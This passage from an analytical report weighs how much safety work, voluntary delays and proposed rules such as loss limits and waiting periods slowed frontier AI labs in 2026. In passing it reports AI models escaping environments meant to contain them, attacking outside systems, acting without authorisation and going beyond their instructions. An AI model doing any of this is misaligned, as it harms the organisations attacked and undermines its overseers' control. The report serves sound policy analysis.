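If the new model would speed up research by 10%, the wait delays research by about 1.3 days. If it would double the speed, the delay is seven days. With six such models a year, the delays would total about a week in the first case and six weeks in the second. The rule therefore slows research only a little while people do most of the work, and more as AI takes over. The rule came a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

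The AI Futures Project also expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic continues it. In its model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Each generation of models helps build the next, so small delays can add up.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 other technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capability leads. Rojas reports that they come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, so their transfer should slow Anthropic's model development more directly than moving product engineers did. Those teams would lose about a tenth of their staff if they had 1,000 people, or a fifth if they had 500. Development would probably slow by a smaller proportion because Claude now leads part of the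 research, but losing experienced leaders may slow it more than losing the same number of other staff.

### The delays by length and cause

Most of these lengths are calculated from dates the developers published. Where a developer published only a month or an event, the table gives the range of possible lengths.

| Case | What had to wait | Weeks | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release | Under 30 | Running tests and safety training |
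| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release | About 40–50 | Wish not to speed up the race |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | General release | Under 15 | Building safeguards |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 | Securing infrastructure |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Reinforcement learning | Unknown; still on hold on 18 August | Running tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release | Probably under 4 | Running tests and securing infrastructure |
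| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models | 1–1.5 | Securing infrastructure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of an upgrade | Under 9 | Failing tests |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | "Several" | Building a safeguard |
| Anthropic's next generation | Pretraining | At least 6 | Securing infrastructure and improving alignment |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Unknown | Building safeguards |
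| Anthropic's new rule | Use of a new model in capability research | 2 for each model | Fixed wait |

Most of these delays would still have happened if every safety test in 2026 had taken no time. OpenAI would still have had to secure its research systems twice, and Anthropic would still have had to build its classifier. Faster tests could have shortened the hold on OpenAI's largest run, because the company was waiting for evidence from smaller runs. They might also have brought Astra's release forward.

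OpenAI paused in July and September because its models had escaped environments that were supposed to contain them. Stronger isolation from the start would have meant doing the security work earlier, but it might have avoided both pauses and the discarded run. Part of the time OpenAI lost was therefore due to inadequate security rather than caution.

Few of the delays came from a capability threshold the company had written down in advance. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra once it suspected Critical cyber ability, but its September pause followed an escape. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training of models it couldn't control, so its November delay was voluntary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step, but developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc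 decisions". An estimate based only on the thresholds in safety frameworks would miss most of the delays in 2026.

### Other reasons to wait

Both companies had ordinary business reasons to stop after their models attacked outside systems, so they might have paused even without a safety framework. Any company whose software had broken into other firms would want to find out why before running it again, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters.

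GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar difficulty, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. A company that cared only about sales might have held it back too, though perhaps not for as long.

Publicity is another possible motive. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. The companies also faced pressure from their own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter about slowing frontier development, and one popular commentator credited it with the summer pauses. But OpenAI had stopped some of its research immediately after the July break-in, so the letter can't be the only cause.

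Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for safety could reassure investors, but a long delay to the next model could worry them. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest listing on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later, too late for good publicity to raise the price of the offering, so the listing is a weak explanation for the delay itself. It may help explain the timing of the announcement.

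A shortage of computing power could cause delays that outsiders can't distinguish from safety delays. Pretraining needs an enormous number of chips in one place, so if a new data centre is late, the run has to wait whether or not the model is safe. The company could then present the wait as caution without waiting any longer than it had to. A phased release also gives a developer time both to watch for misuse and to add servers. No published evidence shows that a shortage caused any of the 2026 delays. A shortage is a poor explanation for the pauses in reinforcement learning, since those runs already had chips. It is harder to rule out for Anthropic's pretraining run, where the best evidence would be a record of how the chips set aside for that run were used in November and December.

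Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Moving more than 100 capability researchers is more convincing evidence of a sacrifice than a late launch, because Anthropic would have no reason to move them if it were only waiting for chips.

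### Delays that nobody announced

Developers choose which delays to disclose, sometimes only afterwards. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks, so the pause had very probably begun before 19 August. If Anthropic had not disclosed the pause, outsiders would have counted OpenAI as the only developer that stopped.

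Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its network. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) mentions the incident but no pause at Meta, so it is unclear whether Meta delayed the model's training or release.

Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic's August risk report describes two internal models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One is about as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely. The other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Anthropic could be holding them back for safety, but also because of the cost of running them or a plan to release something better. Neither model has a release date, so neither appears in any list of delays.

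Announced delays also leave out safety work that a developer plans from the beginning. If a lab schedules six weeks for testing and safeguards and finishes on time, it has no delay to announce, even though it could have released the model six weeks earlier without that work. A less organised lab that forgets to schedule the same work has to announce a six-week delay. Announced delays therefore reflect unplanned safety work better than the total time safety adds, and they tend to make a well-prepared developer look as if its caution didn't slow it down.

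## Whether careful developers fall behind

In the summer of 2026, the two developers with the best safety grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the most capable public models. So a lab can take more care than most of its rivals and still lead, though either company might have been further ahead if it had taken less. Both have rewritten their rules so that they can relax them if rivals catch up or cut corners, which suggests that they expect caution to put them at a disadvantage.

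### Safety grades beside capability scores

Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades into scores from 0 to 4.3. Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 on it.

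The table shows each developer's safety and capability scores. The winter safety scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The capability scores are for each developer's best public model on the date shown. The last column gives the number of models that beat their developer's previous best in the year to 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Safety, winter 2025 | Safety, summer 2026 | Capability, 1 Dec 2025 | Capability, 2 Aug 2026 | New bests in a year |
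|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 150.3 | 161.7 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 153.1 | 154.6 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 133.0 | 154.3 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 141.3 | 152.0 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | 144.8 | 156.4 | 4 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 146.9 | 153.9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 146.5 | 154.4 | 4 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | 135.3 | 142.5 | 1 |

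Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second on both safety and capability, and Mistral ranks last on both. The rank correlation between safety and capability is 0.73 across all nine companies, but without those three it is 0.09, which is almost no relationship.

The two companies with the best safety scores also released improvements most often. Anthropic beat its own best model about every seven weeks, and OpenAI about every nine. Google DeepMind, which had the third-best score, did so only twice in the year, as did xAI, which had a failing grade. These counts partly reflect how finely each company divides its progress into releases.

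The companies whose safety scores fell most were among those that gained least in capability, which suggests that neglecting safety did not make them faster. xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point on safety and gained 7 to 8 points of capability, less than any other company graded both times except Google DeepMind. Meta improved most on both measures, but it started far behind and so had more to copy from competitors. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, so small changes in the safety scores mean little.

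The careful labs' lead looks much smaller on Arena, which measures capability by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic was rated 1,503 and xAI 1,495 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the chess rating formula that Arena uses, an eight-point lead means winning about 51% of votes.

### Nine companies and many explanations

Many of the institute's indicators have little to do with speed. A company can publish its whistleblowing policy or watermark its images without delaying a model. Dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release could delay a release, but the index does not score how long they take. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral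 told Axios that the method penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls.

The companies also differ in ways that probably affect their speed more than safety does. The research company FutureSearch ranked five of them by computing power, with Google first, then xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is nearly the reverse of their ranking by capability, so Anthropic's lead can't come from having more chips. It could come from better staff or research methods, which outsiders can't measure well.

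Differences in revenue also complicate the comparison. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. More revenue pays for more computing power, safety teams and outside testing. A company that succeeds for reasons unrelated to safety could therefore end up with both better models and better safety grades.

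Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations, especially since only three scored a C or better. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on capability in July, higher than any model from seven of the nine companies. The comparison shows that a lab with comparatively strict standards can lead, but not how much faster that lab would have moved with weaker ones.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

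METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines speed from inside a company. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

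METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On its main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR.

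The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may reflect its slow earlier progress. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

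METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Some employees guessed in informal polls that AI had made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those guesses little weight. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether safety work was one of them.

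METR's result doesn't show that Anthropic's standards are free, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. Anthropic had a safety framework in both periods. Let s₁ be the share of its pace that safety work cost in the earlier period, s₂ the share in the later one, and A the acceleration Anthropic would have had without that work. METR would then observe

A × (1 − s₂)/(1 − s₁).

If safety work slowed Anthropic by the same share in both periods, METR's estimate would be 1.9 whether that share was zero or half. If the share rose from 5% to 15%, the acceleration without safety work would have been about 2.1. The estimate counts unreleased models, so holding back a release doesn't reduce it. METR made the estimate too early to include Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run.

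Anthropic's rules may also have restrained it less than they appeared to. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A stricter reading of the rule might have led to precautions sooner.

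### Six weeks in a close race

Epoch AI's data support Amodei's claim that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted a little over three months.

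If Anthropic's pretraining delay sets it back by the full six weeks and its rivals don't slow down, a one-month lead would become a lag of nearly two weeks. A three-month lead would shrink to seven weeks, and a second delay of the same length would cut it to one week.

Anthropic has a much larger margin over Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Six weeks is a fifth of the average gap.

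If the AI Futures Project is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the delay would use up about 3% of a three-month lead. But if Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, each lost week means twice as much lost progress.

Outsiders would struggle to see the effect of a six-week delay in a developer's scores. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024, or 1.6 points every six weeks. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either way, which is equal to almost three months of progress.

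Claude Mythos gives a better idea of what a lead is worth. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by offering only a restricted version from February to June. Epoch AI's scores make this believable. If the February model was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was 6.3 points ahead of OpenAI's best public model in February, or more than five months at the usual rate of progress. When Fable 5 came out in June, it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks.

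That calculation probably overstates the delay caused by safety, because the February model may have been weaker than Fable 5 and safeguards explain only part of the wait. The protection was temporary. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### Rules that loosen when rivals catch up

Companies have little reason to remove a promise that they never expect to hold them back, so changes to their safety frameworks are some evidence of how much they think caution could disadvantage them.

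OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning seems to be that withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once it is available elsewhere.

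Critics saw OpenAI's updated safety framework as a warning that rivals would set the company's standards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

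Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to delay a potentially catastrophic model if its protections weren't ready. Now it would do so only while it believed it was well ahead of its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would overtake it and the world would be no safer. Anthropic held back Mythos while it was ahead, which fits the new rule.

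The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their pledges to pause. Its reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its own changes.

Competition may not be the only reason for the changes. The institute notes that several companies published or rewrote their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company might not want a regulator to hold it to an absolute promise. The changes also show only what companies feared, not how many weeks they had lost. Anthropic voluntarily delayed a pretraining run nine months after dropping its pledge. It may have objected less to a six-week delay than to a promise that could require it to stop indefinitely.

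### The case that care pays

Amodei argues that safety can also help a company compete, in a "Race to the Top". Good practices attract staff and sometimes customers, and rivals then copy those practices to avoid losing out. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

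The evidence on recruitment comes mostly from this account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter. Comparing how many candidates accept offers before and after a company adopts a practice would be a better test.

The evidence that rivals copy each other's safety policies is stronger. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that other companies followed Anthropic's first safety framework within a few months. CA23 (2026), a critic of Anthropic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some competitors' practices. Governments deserve part of the credit, since developers also made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies can also copy weaker promises as easily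 as stronger ones. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic made its own pledge depend on its lead.

The evidence on whether careful developers lose customers is mixed. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than OpenAI's, but buyers may simply have preferred its models. In most of Amodei's own examples, being careful lost money, at least at first. In October he listed nine safety decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Its protections against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors cite the strictness to sell their own products. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

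Fast growth makes delay expensive. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year grows by about 30% in six weeks. If delaying a new model pushed its whole revenue curve back by six weeks, it would earn 23% less at any given time. The real loss should be smaller, because customers keep buying the old models.

A careful developer could still benefit in the long run if the reputation it builds is worth more than the sales it loses. But Amodei accepts that a developer sets an example most effectively when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

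### If one lab paused alone

The closest precedent is Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay, and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of what a longer pause would do now. In early August 2026, Anthropic's best public model was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI's, 19 weeks ahead of Moonshot's and 29 weeks ahead of Google DeepMind's, measured at the frontier's usual rate of progress. If Anthropic had stopped improving its models for three months while the others continued at that rate, it would have ended up ten weeks behind OpenAI but still ahead of the rest. After a year-long pause, it would have been ahead of only Mistral among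 the companies in the table. If progress were twice as fast, these leads would be half as long, and Moonshot would have overtaken Anthropic within three months.

Supporters of a lone pause think that other companies might pause too. A leading lab that stopped and gave a clear reason would put great pressure on its rivals, and governments might take the danger more seriously, as they did when Anthropic restricted Mythos. Opponents reply that a lab can do this only once, and that if nobody followed, it would have given up money and influence it could have used to argue for regulation.

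According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither offered to stop first, so OpenAI could continue through an Anthropic pause without breaking its word.

Some critics think Anthropic plans to pause once it has the most capable AI it can control, and use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 describes this as the company's real strategy and argues that the lead would be less than a month.

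The AI Futures Project thinks that even a much longer lead would be too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed, it would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

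Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he instead proposes a coordinated slowdown and suggests that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so American companies could take that long and keep their lead only if Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls on chips held them back.

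## What legal and shared rules would cost

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, so the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for limits that would slow their rivals too. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly require tests, documents and reports, which cost a frontier developer little compared with training a model. Delays cost much more, but only some rules can impose them.

### What existing rules require

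The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs the Code runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's development. Before putting the model on the market, it has to identify the model's systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to the most capable models) and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

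Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is four weeks, at least twice as long as most outside testers have recently had before a release. A developer can evaluate several risks at once and reuse earlier work that still applies. But if it released a model every seven weeks and started from scratch each time, it would spend more than half the year on these evaluations.

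The developer must complete the full assessment before release, but not before its next training run, so the assessment can delay customers' access without slowing development. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer must also have its safety framework ready at least two weeks before release and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. After release, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. These incident reports take staff time but don't delay the model's release.

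CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The extra work may be small for a developer that already tests carefully.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The law sets no minimum testing period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU Code, so OpenAI didn't need a separate framework for each. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, but it can face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its own published rules.

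The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
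2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers includes a waiting period. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

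### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

The US government has also intervened in individual releases. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

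Officials were worried about cyberattacks. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan's report appeared two days after Altman told staff, so it could not show how long other customers had to wait.

With approvals like these, the delay depends on how fast officials work. If they cleared ten customers every working day, the thousandth would wait 20 weeks. They could shorten the wait by approving customers in groups. Since the request covered only the release, OpenAI could continue training its next model in the meantime.

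The table separates the paperwork from the requirements that can hold up a release.

| Rule | Force | Paperwork | What can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary way to comply | Framework, model report, incident reports | Evaluations of about four weeks; risks the developer finds unacceptable |
| SB 53 | Law | Framework, incident reports | The developer's own published rules |
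| White House Accord | Voluntary | Reports to the board | Problems that auditors find, if the company chooses to wait |
| GPT-5.6 request | Government request | Approval of each customer | The wait for approval |

### Paperwork, tests and lost sales

The European Commission's chapter says that managing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources" but doesn't estimate the cost. A rough calculation suggests that the paperwork is cheap for a frontier developer. Ten full-time employees writing frameworks, preparing model reports and tracking incidents would cost $2.4 million a year, assuming $120 an hour and 2,000 hours each. That is 0.8% of the cost of a $300 million training run. Thorough testing of several checkpoints, with new tasks and human baselines, might add nearly 2%, though a careful developer would do most of that testing without a law.

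A four-week delay to every new model could cost far more than the paperwork. If a company's revenue triples every year and the delays push its revenue curve back by four weeks, it earns about 8% less at any given time. With revenue of $10 billion a year, the company would lose $800 million, more than 300 times the cost of the paperwork. That is an upper limit, because customers keep paying for the old models while they wait.

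Small developers would find the paperwork harder to afford. The same $2.4 million would be 24% of the cost of a $10 million training run. The Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties.

Regulators also need staff. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, about seven for each of 15 developers. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years. With 300 models, the unit would have one person for every three models.

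### When every lab has to wait

Suppose two labs each need 17 weeks of work to produce a new generation of models. The careless lab starts its next run immediately, while the careful lab first waits three weeks for test results. The careless lab therefore produces new generations 18% faster.

Suppose a law makes both labs wait four weeks for tests. Each lab then takes 21 weeks per generation. The careful lab's pace falls by 5% and the careless lab's by 19%, so the careful lab no longer falls behind. The main economic argument for a shared rule is that no lab can overtake another by skipping the tests, although customers still get new models later.

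Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

The same rule can still slow labs by different amounts. A four-week wait slows a lab with a 17-week cycle by 19%, but a lab with a 26-week cycle by only 13%. A regulator may want to slow the fastest labs most, but this could change which lab leads.

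### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that a federal law on frontier AI include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The first three would mostly give outsiders evidence. The speed limit would slow research directly, because a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop better ones.

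Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. If a new model would speed up research by 10%, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research by five to eight days. If the model would double the speed, the delay would be 30 to 45 days.

The waits would also start to overlap. In the year to August 2026, Anthropic beat its best public model about every seven weeks. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep its capability researchers almost two releases behind.

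Amodei wants this law to set a minimum and let states set stricter rules in most areas. He also thinks complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Stricter state laws could add paperwork, but their waiting periods could run at the same time. A company that had to wait 60 days under one law and 90 under another could meet both by waiting 90.

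### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

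As a possible measure, they suggested one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At 80%, the loss is 0.22 and the perplexity is 1.25. Lower is better for both.

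Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's figures, although he recognised that they would help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure and considered the measure a good candidate for tracking progress.

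The burden of such a limit could change quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If labs agreed to stop at a loss 0.05 below the current best, they would reach that limit in under four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

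Pachocki acknowledged that comparing labs is difficult, that a loss score doesn't show what a model can do, that improvements after pretraining don't count, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the numbers.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

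Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A company could also easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. If a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

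Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Companies would find it harder to game several measures at once, but they would have more to argue about when setting each limit.

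### Would a flawed limit still help?

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which would make its loss on normal text infinite. An auditor would spot that trick easily, but might struggle to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to do something other than predict the next token. Even honest experts could disagree about whether such changes were cheating.

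They also worry about an overhang, a stock of better training methods that a lab has discovered but not yet used. If a rule stops labs from training better models but not from improving their methods, a lab can catch up quickly when the rule ends. The rule could then delay progress by much less time than it was in force, as the AI Futures Project expects of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. Rivals might also steal the methods before the rule ends.

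Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforces it. In their view, an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and labs could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually. They would prefer a rule that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter models despite the limit.

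### Moving computing power to customers

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the computing power used to make models more capable. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, this would leave capability research with about as much as it had 21 months earlier. Progress wouldn't necessarily be set back 21 months, because researchers would keep their ideas and could choose their experiments more carefully.

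The company could sell some of the computing power it moved if it had enough customers. Unlike a blocking test, which delays sales, this plan could increase them, at least until rivals not covered by the rule offered better models.

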